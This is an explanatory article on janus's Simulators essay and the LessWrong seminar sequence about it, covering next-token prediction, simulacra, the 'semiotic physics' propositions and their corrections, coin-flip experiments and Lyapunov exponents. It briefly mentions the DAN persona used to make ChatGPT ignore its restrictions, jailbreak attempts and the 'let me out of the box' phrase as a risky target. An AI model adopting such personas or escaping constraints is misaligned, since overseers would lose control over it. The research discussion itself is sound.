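# The Simulators seminar sequence on LessWrong and its examination of the simulator framing of language models

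## The simulator framing and the seminar that discussed it

A large language model is a neural network that continues a piece of text. Research on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, had mostly dealt with machines that pursue goals, and it was unclear how much of that work applied to a program trained only to predict text. In September 2022 the pseudonymous writer janus, then at the AI safety company Conjecture, proposed an answer in the essay *Simulators*. It was published on LessWrong, an online forum where many alignment researchers post their work. *Simulators* describes the model as a simulator and the characters in its text as among the things it simulates. A group that included janus then held a seminar on the essay for several months and began posting its notes on LessWrong in January 2023.

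### Next-token prediction and repeated sampling

Language models work with tokens, units of text that may be a word or part of one. In training, the model receives a stretch of existing text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training procedure then adjusts the network based on the token that actually follows. janus gives the example "The answer is a question", which yields four exercises: the model predicts "answer" from "The", "is" from "The answer", and so on. Researchers call this self-supervised learning because the correct answers come from the text itself and nobody has to label them. A model with only this training is a base model. Chat assistants are trained further, but both janus and the seminar focused mainly on base models.

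A base model returns only probabilities for the next token. To generate text, a program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the prompt and runs the model again on the longer text. This loop can go on indefinitely, and because each draw is random, one prompt can lead to many different continuations. An image classifier cannot be looped this way because its output is a label rather than an image.

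How closely those continuations resemble the training text depends on how training scores the predictions. The usual score is log-loss: the penalty for each prediction is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came. Suppose that after a certain prompt the next token is "yes" 70% of the time and "no" 30% of the time. A model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 pays 0.357 when "yes" comes and 1.204 when "no" comes, which averages to 0.611. An overconfident model that predicts 0.9 pays only 0.105 for each "yes" but 2.303 for each "no", and its average is 0.765. Hedging at 0.5 costs 0.693 every time. In general, a prediction of *q* costs on average

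−0.7 ln(*q*) − 0.3 ln(1 − *q*),

and this expression is smallest at exactly *q* = 0.7.

Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule, meaning that the best strategy is to report the true probabilities. Some plausible scores lack this property. If a model earned points equal to the probability it had placed on the correct token, reporting the true probability of 0.7 for "yes" would earn 0.58 points on average, while claiming certainty in "yes" would earn 0.7. Under log-loss, a model that gets closer to the optimum also gets closer to the real mixture of continuations in its data, and text sampled from it becomes statistically harder to tell from that data. janus cautions that training data cover only some of the possible prompts, and that several different rules may fit the data equally well but disagree on prompts the data do not contain.

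### Simulators and simulacra

In janus's usage, a simulator is a model that is trained to predict data and, when run repeatedly, produces continuations that follow the patterns of that data. The data could be language, code, pixels or the states of a game. A simulacrum (plural simulacra) is anything that appears in the output, such as a character, an object or a scene.

Given the prompt "The lighthouse keeper swung the lantern to warn the ship away. At the wheel, the smuggler laughed and", a base model might continue with the smuggler steering for a hidden channel while the keeper runs to ring the bell. The model is the simulator, and the keeper, the smuggler, the ship and the lantern are simulacra. Only the keeper and the smuggler have goals. The keeper wants the ship gone and the smuggler wants to land, and the same network produces the actions of both. If the next paragraph moves to a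 customs office in London, both characters may disappear for good, since nothing in the network's training favored keeping them.

janus explains the distinction by way of physics. Physical laws govern stones and people alike, and a person's wishes are not wishes of the laws. When a student fails an exam, nobody concludes that the laws of physics have not mastered the course, since another student, under the same laws, passes. A model's failure on one prompt is likewise weak evidence about what it would produce on a different one, and janus thought that researchers kept underestimating GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, because they ignored this. (The essay uses "GPT" for any model of this general design trained on next-token prediction.)

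The analogy is imperfect, as janus acknowledges. A physical state contains everything that affects what happens next, but two sentences about a lighthouse leave out nearly everything about the scene and their author. The model has to fill in the missing details as it continues the text, which requires knowledge of ships and smugglers that the prompt does not contain.

### Agents, oracles, genies and tools

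Alignment researchers already had terms for kinds of advanced AI, many of them from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. An agent acts to achieve an objective, an oracle gives true answers to questions, a genie carries out a command and then waits for the next, and a tool performs one specific task. janus argues that a base model can behave like any of these when the prompt calls for it, but that training did not optimize it to be any of them. GPT generated the essay's short definition of a simulator, as a system optimized for realism and nothing else, after janus gave it the name and the older definitions to see whether it would infer the right meaning.

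janus rejects the term "oracle" because training rewards the likely next token, whether or not it is true. A model that could write only truths would be bad at predicting fiction, or the posts of people who are wrong. The text that follows a question may also be more questions, or a story in which somebody asks it, instead of an answer. janus objects more briefly to "genie" and "tool", because following instructions and doing useful jobs are small parts of what human text contains. janus also rejects "behavior cloning", the imitation of a demonstrator's recorded actions, because the term suggests a single demonstrator and because most prompts that people write never occurred in the training data.

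"Agent" is harder to dismiss, because the text so often contains agents. The essayist Gwern had suggested that people who use GPT for long enough come to think of it as an agent that cares only about playing roles. janus replies that such an agent should also steer the text towards passages that are easy to predict, try to become a better predictor, and resist being switched off. Training gives no incentive for any of this. It scores each prediction against the token that came next in somebody else's writing, and the model never generates text of its own whose consequences could be scored. This argument is about what training rewards, and a network might still acquire goals of its own. janus assumes that it has not, and lists how to test that assumption among the open problems.

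This implies what janus calls the prediction orthogonality thesis, that a system trained purely to predict can produce agents that pursue any goal, well or badly. The name alludes to the older orthogonality thesis, which holds that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. If agents with every sort of goal are possible and in principle predictable, then one predictor can produce them all. The predictor's ability limits how competent these agents can be, but even a very good predictor can produce incompetent ones.

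The thesis concerns what is possible, not which agents a given prompt will call up or whether they will be harmless. In *Taming Simulators*, Bereska and Gavves (2023) concluded from this that alignment research should turn towards the simulacra and towards agents that developers make by training simulators further. Their example is a hero in a story, whose enemies make the plot more predictable and the hero's life worse.

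### How much the word "simulator" claims

Bereska and Gavves also adopted a stronger claim, which they call the simulator hypothesis, that a text predictor optimized strongly enough will simulate the causal processes behind the text, including human thought. Charlie Steiner, a member of the seminar, warned against building anything like this into the basic idea. In a comment on *Simulators*, Steiner wrote that the simulation is the generation of text, where the text so far is the simulated world and the model is the learned rule for advancing it. Steiner thought it a mistake to picture the network running a model of the physical Earth forward to predict what somebody types next.

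Oliver Habryka, who thought the essay's core thesis was wrong, answered that Steiner's version requires so little that almost any system that feeds its output back into itself would qualify, including AlphaZero, a game-playing program that searches ahead move by move. Steiner replied that AlphaZero cannot be configured in the same way. Given the first 20 moves of a game by chess champion Magnus Carlsen, it will not go on to play like Carlsen, because its training favors winning moves over typical ones.

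Habryka also complained that readers had drawn false conclusions from the essay, including that language models could not surpass people at various tasks. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of the alignment field, offers a counterexample. The internet probably contains a list of large numbers, each followed by its two prime factors. A model would have to factor the numbers to predict the list, even though whoever made it only had to multiply primes together.

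Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, defended the essay in the same exchange on more modest grounds. He argued that one can guess what a base model will write by working out which real-world process most probably produced the prompt and what that process would write next. Shah granted that this method fails for factoring and does not describe how the network works internally, but he thought it a good first approximation. On this reading, the framing can still be used to predict what base models write, without relying on the stronger hypothesis.

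### The seminar and its assumptions

The participants had all read janus's essay beforehand. They considered the theory unfinished, and wrote on the LessWrong page of the *Simulator seminar sequence* that they met to discover its "central structures and open problems". They hoped that publishing would draw in other researchers. Bereska and Gavves's reference list names ten authors for the opening post, several under forum names: Jan Kirchner, Charlie Steiner, Logan Riggs, janus, jacquesthibs, metasemi, Michael Oesterle, L. Teixeira, peligrietzer and remember. Kirchner, listed first, was a doctoral student in computational neuroscience at the Max Planck Institute for Brain Research in Frankfurt.

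The opening post lists five assumptions that the group took as given. Members held them to varying degrees and agreed to postpone debating them so that the sessions could make progress. The group invited readers to question all five.

1. Aligning AI is a crucial task, and rapid gains in capability make it pressing.
2. The core of the problem involves "deconfusion research", which means turning vague notions into concepts clear enough to reason with. The group wanted to proceed from philosophy to mathematics, then to algorithms and finally to working systems, and to find unknown unknowns on the way.
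3. The problem is hard because its object does not exist yet. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with broadly human-level abilities or better, would differ fundamentally from anything known, and people might get only a short time to act and no second attempt.
4. Evidence still counts as it comes in. The group thought it more plausible than not that GPT would be a core component of AGI.
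5. AI may itself speed up alignment research. The group called this "accelerating alignment" and related it to older proposals, among them iterated amplification and distillation, in which a person works with copies of a model and a new model then learns to imitate the whole team.

The third and fourth assumptions are in tension. If AGI will be unlike anything known, it is not obvious why anyone would learn much about it from a 2022 text predictor. The bet on GPT as a component of AGI reconciles the two assumptions, and the case for a theory of simulators depends heavily on that bet. One reader immediately objected to the fifth assumption because they thought it avoided the hard parts of alignment.

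### What the group published

On LessWrong's index page *Simulator Theory*, janus's essay is dated 2 September 2022 and the seminar's opening post 2 January 2023. The opening post contains the assumptions, a summary of the essay, and a short case for using simulators in alignment work. janus's "Simulacra are Things", a brief piece on what the word "simulacra" covers, followed on 8 January.

The seminar's second post, published on 3 January, introduces semiotic physics, the group's name for the study of regularities in how a simulator's text develops. Language models summarized the transcript of a session and wrote parts of the post from those summaries. The authors then checked the result for conceptual accuracy but left many of its oddities in place. According to janus, GPT came up with some of the propositions and proof sketches. Readers soon found that both propositions were incorrect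 as stated, and on 21 February Kirchner took full responsibility and issued a corrected version. The group asked readers to treat the whole sequence as incomplete notes.

For the conceptual side, the revised post refers readers to metasemi's *A note on semiotic physics*, dated 11 February. metasemi describes the note as an attempt to explain the idea to themselves and credits the content to janus and Kirchner. Its main point is that "predicts the next token" is an accurate but incomplete description of GPT. The description leaves out what happens when the model runs repeatedly. The text could have branched at every step, so a single prompt has a tree of possible continuations.

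The second post ends by announcing a next article on "evidential simulations", a complementary framework for the more ontological questions in simulator theory. No article of that name appears in LessWrong's index or in the list of posts on Kirchner's profile.

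## Text generation as a dynamical system: definitions, coin flips and two propositions

The seminar's second post opens with a story that GPT wrote in the clipped style of anonymous message boards. In it, a lawyer gets a call in the middle of the night from a frantic Google employee, who says the company's chatbot has become sentient and wants legal representation. Jan Kirchner and the other authors list three things nobody could do with such a text: explain why the model produced exactly this continuation, identify which properties of a text predict how it continues, and change those properties to get a desired result.

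One true answer is that the program drew each token at random from the model's probabilities, and another is that the training data made a story like this one fairly likely. The authors compare such answers to saying that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, will win its game, which is correct but doesn't explain how. They hoped to explain more with dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of how something changes over time under a fixed rule. In *A note on semiotic physics*, metasemi likens the project to an early stage of physics, in which people watch what happens and try to infer the laws behind it.

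### One step of generation

Let *T* be the set of all tokens that a model can use. GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, has 50,257 of them. A trajectory is a finite sequence of tokens from *T*, in practice the prompt and everything generated so far. The transition rule, θ, is a function that takes a trajectory and returns a probability for each token in *T*. The sampling procedure, φ, picks one token from those with a probability above zero. The evolution operator, ψ, attaches that token to the end of the trajectory:

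ψ(*s*) = *s* φ(*s*)

Here *s* is the trajectory, and writing two things side by side means joining them.

Suppose the trajectory is "The ship left the" and θ returns 0.5 for "harbor", 0.3 for "port", 0.15 for "dock" and 0.05 for all other tokens together. If φ picks "port", ψ returns "The ship left the port". The next step applies θ to this longer trajectory. If θ now gives "at" a probability of 0.4, the chance that the original prompt continues with "port at" is 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. The probability of any longer continuation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each calculated from everything before that token.

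Training fixes θ, so the same trajectory always gets the same probabilities, and all the chance is in φ. A user can remove even that by choosing greedy sampling, which always takes the most probable token. (The post calls single tokens the states of the system. Several readers wanted to call the whole sequence the state, but the calculations come out the same either way.)

Nobody could study θ by listing its values. GPT-2 reads up to 1,024 tokens at once, which allows about 10^4814 full-length trajectories. Most are gibberish, but the meaningful ones are still far too many to list, so the authors looked for regularities in a much smaller case.

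### The semiotic coin

The coin-flip experiment used ada, a small model from OpenAI's GPT-3 family, with the probability of every token set to zero except " 0" and " 1", each with its leading space. The model could then produce only strings of zeros and ones, which stood for tails and heads.

Ada simulated a fair coin poorly. Its sequences ended in 0 much more often than in 1, and the probability of each result depended on the earlier ones. With a fair coin, every sequence of *n* flips has probability 2^−*n*, so each extra flip halves it. With ada, the probability of the most likely sequence of length *n* fell much more slowly as *n* grew. That sequence repeated a single token, because after four or five repetitions the model assigned a probability close to 1 to the same token.

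An invented coin shows how large this effect can be. Its first flip is fair, and each later flip repeats the previous result 90% of the time. The probability of ten zeros in a row is 0.5 × 0.9^9 = 0.194, compared with 0.001 for a fair coin. For twenty zeros, it is 0.068, compared with about one in a million. In the long run, this coin still gives as many zeros as ones. Repetition alone therefore cannot explain ada's preference for 0, which requires a transition rule that treats the two tokens differently.

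A predictor can be right to expect a run of zeros to continue, because the run is evidence about what kind of string it belongs to. Someone who starts out considering every possible bias of a coin equally likely and then sees *n* zeros and no ones should give the next zero a probability of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), which is 6/7 after five flips. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025), models that had enough flips in their prompts revised their estimates of a coin's bias roughly this way.

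### Later experiments with random choices

Researchers have since run similar tests on much stronger models, and the bias remains. In *Flipping Against All Odds*, Xiao, Zenn and colleagues (2025) told Meta's Llama 3.1 70B the probability of a 1 and asked it for a single 0 or 1, repeating this 100 times for each of 101 probabilities between 0 and 1. When the prompt stated only the probability of a 1, the share of ones was off by 25 percentage points on average. With the best of four wordings, which stated both probabilities, the error was still 12 points. The same model was much better at recognizing the right distribution than at producing it. It was good at judging whether a list of 100 flips, made by an ordinary computer program, came from a coin with a given bias.

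The language of the prompt also affects the result. In *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost always answered "Tails" when asked in English, Chinese or Spanish for a fair coin toss, but leaned towards "Heads" when asked in French.

These models had all gone through post-training, whereas the seminar was mainly interested in base models. Gu, De and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of model in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* by asking for a random digit from 0 to 9 and reading the probabilities directly. The base version of OLMo 3 7B, an open model, gave each digit a probability between 5.7% and 13.6%. The version trained further for reasoning gave the digit 3 a probability of 69%. Post-training seems to have made the bias much worse, so the results for assistants probably overstate how biased base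 models are.

Gu and colleagues also tested whether earlier results affect later ones. They showed Gemini 2.5 Pro all the digits it had already picked and asked for another. It tended to avoid the most recent digit, whereas ada had tended to repeat its last result. The setups differ, since ada was continuing a bare string and Gemini was following an instruction, but the contrast is a reason not to assume that generated text generally repeats itself.

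Whether any of this counts as a failed simulation depends on what is being simulated. *Heads or Tails* (2025) proposes a formal test, under which a model simulates a fair coin for an observer if its answers to that observer's prompts have the same distribution as the coin's results. Ada fails this test. In janus's usage, however, a simulator follows the patterns of its training data, and most strings of zeros and ones that people put on the internet are not records of fair coin flips.

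### Proposition 1: long sequences become unlikely

The post's two propositions generalize from the coin to any transition rule. Both concern token bridges, sequences of a given length *B* that start with one chosen token and end with another. "Cat and a dog" is a bridge from "cat" to "dog", and so is "cat versus a dog". (The post gives the length of the first as 3, which is the number of steps, but its formulas count tokens, which makes it 4.)

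Proposition 1 originally stated that for any two end tokens, the probability of a bridge between them falls steadily toward zero as the bridge gets longer. A commenter named Erik pointed out that a model will probably assign a higher probability to the sequence 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 than to the shorter sequence 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 10. The proof sketch had left out the probability of the final token, which is high after a complete count and low after a jump. Kirchner agreed and explained that the group had meant to describe what happens when tokens are added to one particular sequence. The sequence's probability can then never rise, since each new token multiplies it by a number no greater than 1.

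It need not approach zero, though. A coin that always lands on 0 produces an endless run of zeros with probability 1. Kirchner responded to comments of this kind by requiring the transition rule to be "non-degenerate", at first without an exact definition. Erik took the word to mean that no probability is exactly 1, and showed that this is too weak. Suppose that the successive zeros in a run have probabilities 1 − 1/*n*², starting from *n* = 2, so that the factors are 3/4, 8/9, 15/16 and so on. All are below 1, but their product up to *n* = *m* is

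(*m* + 1) / (2*m*),

which is 0.55 at *m* = 10 and approaches 1/2. The factors get close to 1 so quickly that the run has an even chance of continuing forever. Another reader, a mathematician, complained a month after publication that the error was still there, and wrote that it would be embarrassing to show the post to others while taking it seriously.

The revised version of 21 February defines the condition properly. A transition rule is non-degenerate if there is a fixed number ε above zero such that, with at most a finite number of exceptions, no token gets a probability above 1 − ε. This makes the proof short. Leaving the exceptions aside, the probability of a sequence of *B* tokens is a product of *B* factors, none larger than 1 − ε, so it is at most (1 − ε)^*B*, which approaches zero as *B* grows. For example, if no token gets a probability above 99%, a given sequence of 1,000 tokens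 has a probability of at most about 0.00004.

This proof is correct, but its condition is stricter than necessary. A reasoner who starts out ignorant of a coin's bias violates the condition, because the probability it gives to another zero after *n* zeros, (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), eventually exceeds any limit below 1. Yet this reasoner gives *n* zeros in a row a probability of 1/(*n* + 1), which still approaches zero, though slowly.

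One commenter doubted that real models satisfy the condition, since a model may become more and more certain of a phrase the more often it repeats. Another gave a good reason to think they do. Language models usually end in a softmax, a function that turns scores into probabilities and never returns exactly 0 or 1, so the most likely token after any input has a probability below 1. Models also read only a limited number of tokens, so there are finitely many possible inputs, and the highest of these probabilities is also below 1. This assumes that the computer doesn't round it up to 1.

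Convergence to the limit may still be slow. Once a run of zeros fills the model's context window, the input stops changing, and so does the probability of another zero. If that probability is 0.9999, the run's probability takes almost 7,000 more tokens to halve. The post acknowledges that a model in a very strong loop might violate the condition, and in the coin experiment a model enters such a loop.

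### Proposition 2: adding up the bridges

Proposition 1 covers one sequence at a time, but there are usually many routes from one token to another. Someone worried about a model might want the total probability that it reaches a particular token by any route. The authors mention the token that ends a text, and phrases like "let me out of the box". Adding up all the routes is generally infeasible because their number grows exponentially with length, and Proposition 2 was supposed to avoid having to do so.

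The first version had "Left to the reader as an exercise" in place of a proof. One commenter could not tell what it meant, since the length *B* went to infinity on one side of the equation but still appeared on the other. Kirchner replied that the line had been tongue-in-cheek and that the statement was wrong, and apologized for wasting people's time.

Erik disputed the proposition itself. If a text begins with "This", the first word provides almost no information about the word 1,000 tokens later. The probability of finding a particular word there should be that word's usual frequency, which does not shrink as the distance grows. Kirchner answered that janus had the same intuition, and argued that over long distances all bridges are about equally hard to make, so only the general likelihood of the end token matters. Erik accepted that some systems might behave as the proposition required,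 but saw no reason why all should.

The revised proposition uses a quantity called the average action of a bridge:

*J* = −(1/*B*) ln *P*(bridge)

*J* is a bridge's average improbability per token, and the likeliest bridge has the lowest value, *J*min. For a fair coin, *J* is ln 2, or about 0.693, for every bridge. Proposition 2 states that as *B* grows, (1/*B*) ln *P*(all bridges) approaches the same limit as −*J*min, so the total probability decays at the same exponential rate as the probability of the likeliest bridge alone. The sequence calls this a large deviation principle, after a technique from statistical mechanics for estimating the chances of rare events. It would replace a huge sum with a search for the likeliest bridge, although the sequence concedes that in the worst case this search could require listing every bridge.

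Their proof divides the probability of every other bridge by that of the likeliest one and calls for the sum of these ratios, here *R*. The total is then the probability of the likeliest bridge times (1 + *R*), and taking logarithms gives

(1/*B*) ln *P*(all bridges) = −*J*min + (1/*B*) ln(1 + *R*).

In the next step of the proof, all other bridges have a higher average action, so each ratio in *R* shrinks rapidly to zero as *B* grows, and the last term disappears.

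This step is a mistake, and Kirchner wrote in the comments that he would not be shocked if some remained. The following check goes beyond the published comments. A fair coin has 2^(*B*−2) bridges of length *B* from 0 to 0, because only the flips between the two ends can vary. Each bridge has probability 2^−*B*, so their total probability is 1/4 at every length, which is consistent with the first and last flips being independent. According to Proposition 2, the total should instead halve with every added flip.

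The proof does not account for the new terms that *R* gains as *B* grows. For the fair coin, the individual terms do not shrink either, because all bridges are equally likely and every ratio is 1. The argument also fails for the invented coin that repeats itself 90% of the time, even though that coin has a single most likely bridge from 0 to 0, the one with only zeros. Changing one zero between the endpoints to a one replaces two repetitions with two switches, which divides the bridge's probability by 81 whatever its length. At length 100, there are 98 places to make that change, and the 98 resulting bridges are together more likely than the one with only zeros.

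| Length *B* | Probability of the all-zero bridge | Total for all bridges from 0 to 0 | Share of the all-zero bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.328 | 0.352 | 93% |
| 10 | 0.194 | 0.284 | 68% |
| 20 | 0.068 | 0.254 | 27% |
| 50 | 0.003 | 0.250 | 1% |

The non-degeneracy condition that makes Proposition 1 true also makes Proposition 2 false for at least one end token in any model with a finite vocabulary, including the coin flips. For a fixed first token, the totals for all possible last tokens add up to the probability of the first token, because some token has to come last. This sum is the same at every length, so the totals cannot all approach zero. But under a non-degenerate rule every single bridge decays at least as fast as (1 − ε)^*B*, and Proposition 2 would then make every total decay exponentially too.

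The authors report that their data from ada fit the proposition. This is probably because ada's loops bring both sides of the equation close to zero. The probability of ending in 0 stays high, so its logarithm divided by *B* is nearly zero. The most likely sequence consists of tokens with probabilities near 1, so its average action is also small. The fit would then come from an almost degenerate transition rule. The authors also suggest applying the principle to events such as "at least two times heads". For ten fair flips, that event has a probability of 0.99, while each sequence in it has a probability of 0.001.

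Large deviation theory does work for coins if one accounts for the number of sequences as well as the probability of each. The chance that at least 80% of *B* fair flips are heads falls roughly as exp(−0.193*B*), far more slowly than the probability of any individual sequence, which falls as exp(−0.693*B*). The rates differ by 0.5 per flip because the number of sequences with that many heads grows with *B*. In statistical mechanics this contribution is the entropy, and Proposition 2 leaves it out.

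The shortcut still works when a few bridges account for most of the probability, or more exactly when *R* grows more slowly than exponentially. Short bridges can qualify, as the first row of the table shows, and so can stretches where the model is almost certain of each token, such as a memorized passage or a loop. In other cases, the probability of the most likely bridge is only a lower bound on the total, as a commenter had noted. Using it to estimate how often a model will reach a dangerous phrase can therefore understate the risk, since many individually improbable routes can add up to a substantial probability. The post's later definitions, including those of attractors and Lyapunov exponents, do not depend on either proposition.

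## What counts as a state, a simulated thing and a law in generated text

The seminar borrowed its vocabulary from physics, and many comments on its posts debated whether the words fit. The most disputed word was "state". In dynamical systems theory, a system's state is everything one needs to know about it at a given moment to predict what it will do next, or at least the probabilities. Kirchner used the word for a single token. Michael Oesterle and metasemi, two other members of the seminar, had argued before publication that it should mean the whole sequence, and several readers later raised the same objection.

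### Single tokens and whole sequences

Kirchner made this choice because it made the mathematics cleaner and matched a geometric intuition. If a system's position alone determines where it goes next, its state is that position, not the path it took to get there. In other systems, the movement also depends on the direction the system came from, but Kirchner would still call only the position the state.

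Physicists usually include a ball's velocity in its state, because a ball one meter above the ground may be rising or falling. By the same standard, the state of a text is everything in the model's context window, because the probabilities of the next token depend on all of it. The post is inconsistent on this point, since one of its footnotes estimates the number of possible states from GPT-2's vocabulary and context length, which amounts to counting each possible sequence as a state.

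How much of the past matters varies from text to text. For flips of a fair coin, earlier results don't matter at all. For the invented coin that repeats its last result 90% of the time, that result is enough. Someone estimating the bias of an unknown coin needs the number of zeros and the number of ones so far, but not their order. In pi, the latest digit does not determine the next, since 3.14159265358 has a 5 followed by a 9, another by a 3 and another by an 8. A person who knows that the number is pi needs only to know how many digits have come so far, but a model has to recognize pi from the digits themselves.

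Treating the whole sequence as the state is therefore the safe choice, but it has two drawbacks. As one commenter on *Simulators* noted, any random process depends only on its present state if that state includes the entire history, so describing text this way reveals nothing about its structure. A growing sequence also never returns to an earlier state, which is a problem for authors who hoped to apply results such as Poincaré's recurrence theorem, which is about systems that come back close to where they started.

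### Details that the text leaves open

Vojtěch Kovařík, an alignment researcher with a background in mathematics and game theory, wrote the longest criticism and also complained about the uncorrected proof of Proposition 1. Kovařík thought that the trouble with "state" pointed to deeper problems in the simulator framing. If a model simulates a situation that changes over time, a single word is too small to be a state, just as a pixel is too small to be a state of a film. Texts also don't simply follow events, since novels jump between characters and into flashbacks, and films on television stop for commercials. Kovařík asked where the simulation would end if the model simulated the author instead. If a writer loses a day job halfway through a book and the second half turns darker, predicting it might require simulating the writer's whole world.

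Kovařík's next example was a story about a princess. The storyteller may picture her in a blue dress and never mention it, so the text is at best a "rendering of a state". With a language model, the dress may not have a definite color. Kovařík suggested that the model keeps a set of possible situations and rules some of them out as the text goes on. If somebody asks about the dress, the answer "blue" narrows the set but still leaves many shades.

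A footnote in the Simulators seminar sequence had made a similar point, that a character's intentions or past are often decided only when sampling produces the words for them. Suppose a model is about to name the color of a character's dress and gives "blue" a probability of 0.5, "red" 0.3 and "green" 0.2. Before the draw, there is no fact about the dress's color. Drawing "red" adds log2(1/0.3), or about 1.7, bits of information that were in neither the prompt nor the network, and the model conditions all later text on it. This limits what any theory of generated text can explain. The sequence acknowledges that sometimes the best available answer to why a model wrote something is that it was possible.

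Kovařík's main objection was that narrowing down the possible situations cannot fully explain what GPT does. After a long story about a princess in a blue dress, the user may refer to the dress as red. None of the remaining situations fits the text, yet the model continues it. Kovařík concluded that GPT can act as a simulator but is not one.

This objection is weaker against Charlie Steiner's reading, in which the text so far is the simulated world. Human writing is full of slips, corrections and unreliable narrators, so a text in which somebody calls a blue dress red has likely continuations, such as another character correcting the mistake. The model can rank these continuations without simulating a consistent princess. But this reading gives up the idea that generation moves a single situation forward in time, which was much of the framing's appeal.

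### One simulacrum, many texts

The seminar's second post ties each simulacrum to one trajectory. Vladimir Nesov, a frequent commenter on LessWrong, objected that simulacra are objects of meaning, such as characters and perhaps concepts, and are only weakly connected to any one text. A trajectory usually contains several of them, as the lighthouse story contains both a keeper and a smuggler. The same keeper can turn up in many other stories, and Nesov thought it would take a large number of those stories to give an adequate picture of the keeper.

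janus agreed and posted the text of "Simulacra are Things", a note written about a year before. It describes simulacra as relating to a simulator the way things relate to physics. A simulated Eliezer Yudkowsky consists physically of text, but he ends when the scene moves on without him, while the text continues. Things can also overlap and contain one another. A person is a thing, and so are a person's hand and a couple. Even a random collection of atoms from across the universe is technically a thing, though nobody has a reason to name it. People name the parts of the world that help them explain and predict, and janus thought they should pick out simulacra in the same way.

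Nesov and janus still disagreed about whether a simulacrum's name should also refer to a single appearance of it. Nesov compared a simulacrum to a phased array, a group of transmitters that produce one beam together. Each appearance is like one transmitter, a small part of the array rather than a copy of it. janus called this view coherent and "very Platonic", but preferred to use the name for both the single appearance and the whole. janus's example was DAN, a persona that users prompted ChatGPT to adopt so that it would ignore its restrictions. People say "DAN" for the character in one conversation and for the whole phenomenon. Nesov replied that the phenomenon comes first, because a change to one instance generalizes to the others.

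The choice affects what counts as evidence about a character. Suppose the lighthouse keeper stands his ground in one story but runs away in 900 of 1,000 others that start from similar prompts. A reader of the first story alone would call him brave. On Nesov's view he is mostly a coward, and it takes many samples to find this out.

### Prediction without a simulation inside

Oliver Habryka's review of *Simulators* led to a long argument about whether predicting text involves simulating anything within the network. The programmer and writer Zack M. Davis defended the essay but agreed that language models are predictors, that they probably do not step a simulation forward internally, and that janus might have chosen a better word. Davis's main point was that training on prediction copies intelligence from data, an idea that would have sounded absurd in 2014, when Bostrom discussed oracles, genies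 and tools. Training fits a curve to the internet, which contains a great deal of knowledge and reasoning. Davis also found "simulacrum" a useful word for the assistant that users talk to, since that character is not the AI itself.

Habryka accepted the term "prediction objective" but argued that many sentences in the essay then stop making sense. The essay defines a simulation as an imitation of a real process over time and repeatedly describes the model as the rule that moves such a process forward. Habryka doubted that models produce humanlike text this way. An actor preparing a role thinks about the historical period and which scenes will be hard, and may solve a problem with their own knowledge before adapting the solution to what the character could have thought of. None of this simulates the character's mind, and a network might use similar shortcuts.

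Several participants shared Steiner's reading and answered that the essay makes no claim about the network's internals. They considered how the network arrives at its probabilities a separate question, and one thought it highly unlikely that it does so by simulation. A former physicist compared two kinds of weather forecast. Conventional models divide the atmosphere into cells and calculate how they interact, whereas DeepMind's GraphCast learns patterns from past weather and applies them to the present. The commenter wanted to call the conventional approach emulation and GraphCast's approach simulation, and thought readers who confused the two had misunderstood janus.

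By the end of the exchange, nobody was defending the idea that a network runs a human mind forward step by step. The remaining question was whether the weaker claim is useful. Steiner, one of its defenders, admitted that the framing is no more accurate than thinking directly about next-token prediction, but argued that it compresses the relevant ideas and so makes it easier to think of new ones, including prompts for base models. That is a claim about convenience, and testing it would require evidence about researchers.

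### From tokens to meanings

Laws of text would have to cover meaning as well as tokens. "The ship left the harbor" and "The vessel sailed out of port" have almost the same meaning but few words in common, while replacing "harbor" with "hangar" changes only one word but makes the ship an aircraft. The seminar therefore added a function that maps a text to its meaning and a distance between meanings. As a practical way to do this, it proposed a sentence encoder, a program that turns texts into lists of numbers, with similar lists for similar meanings. It noted that this may be circular, since such encoders are themselves language models.

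With a distance, one can ask whether two similar texts grow apart. The usual measure is the Lyapunov exponent, λ. If two trajectories start a small distance *d*(0) apart, then after *n* steps their distance is roughly

*d*(*n*) ≈ *d*(0) exp(λ*n*).

Over 23 tokens, the distance grows tenfold if λ = 0.1 per token and shrinks to a tenth if λ = −0.1. When λ is positive, the Lyapunov time, 1/λ, roughly measures how long a text stays related to its starting point. The exponent was expected to be low for a prompt that opens a Shakespeare poem, because the model is likely to continue with the familiar lines. It was expected to be somewhat higher for "Good evening, this is the 9 o'clock" and higher still for a story generated from an arbitrary string of characters.

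The definition is not straightforward to apply to text, because it assumes that the initial distance can be as small as one likes, but the smallest possible change to a text is one token. Sampling also complicates the comparison, because two runs from the same prompt usually diverge even though their initial distance is zero. One would have to remove the randomness, for instance with greedy sampling, or compare averages over many runs.

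The seminar used these ideas to define three kinds of sequence:

| Kind | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Attractor | Small changes at the start make little difference to the continuation (negative λ) | ChatGPT answering many different jailbreak attempts by stating that it is a language model trained by OpenAI |
| Chaotic | Small changes at the start can lead to very different continuations (positive λ) | A story generated without randomness from an arbitrary seed, where changing the seed changes the story |
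| Absorbing | Once generation is there, it cannot easily leave | A run of zeros in the coin experiment |

A sequence can be an attractor, which generated text tends to reach, without being absorbing, which would mean that text rarely leaves it. The reverse is also possible: a model may rarely fall into a loop but take a long time to leave it. If each token has a 1% chance of breaking the loop, the loop lasts 100 tokens on average.

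One commenter found a flaw in the definition of chaotic sequences, which is the same as that of attractors but with the sign of λ reversed. An attractor can sensibly be located at the end of a text, where different paths meet, but chaos should be located at the beginning, where paths separate, so there is no reason to attribute it to any one ending.

### Attractors in later experiments

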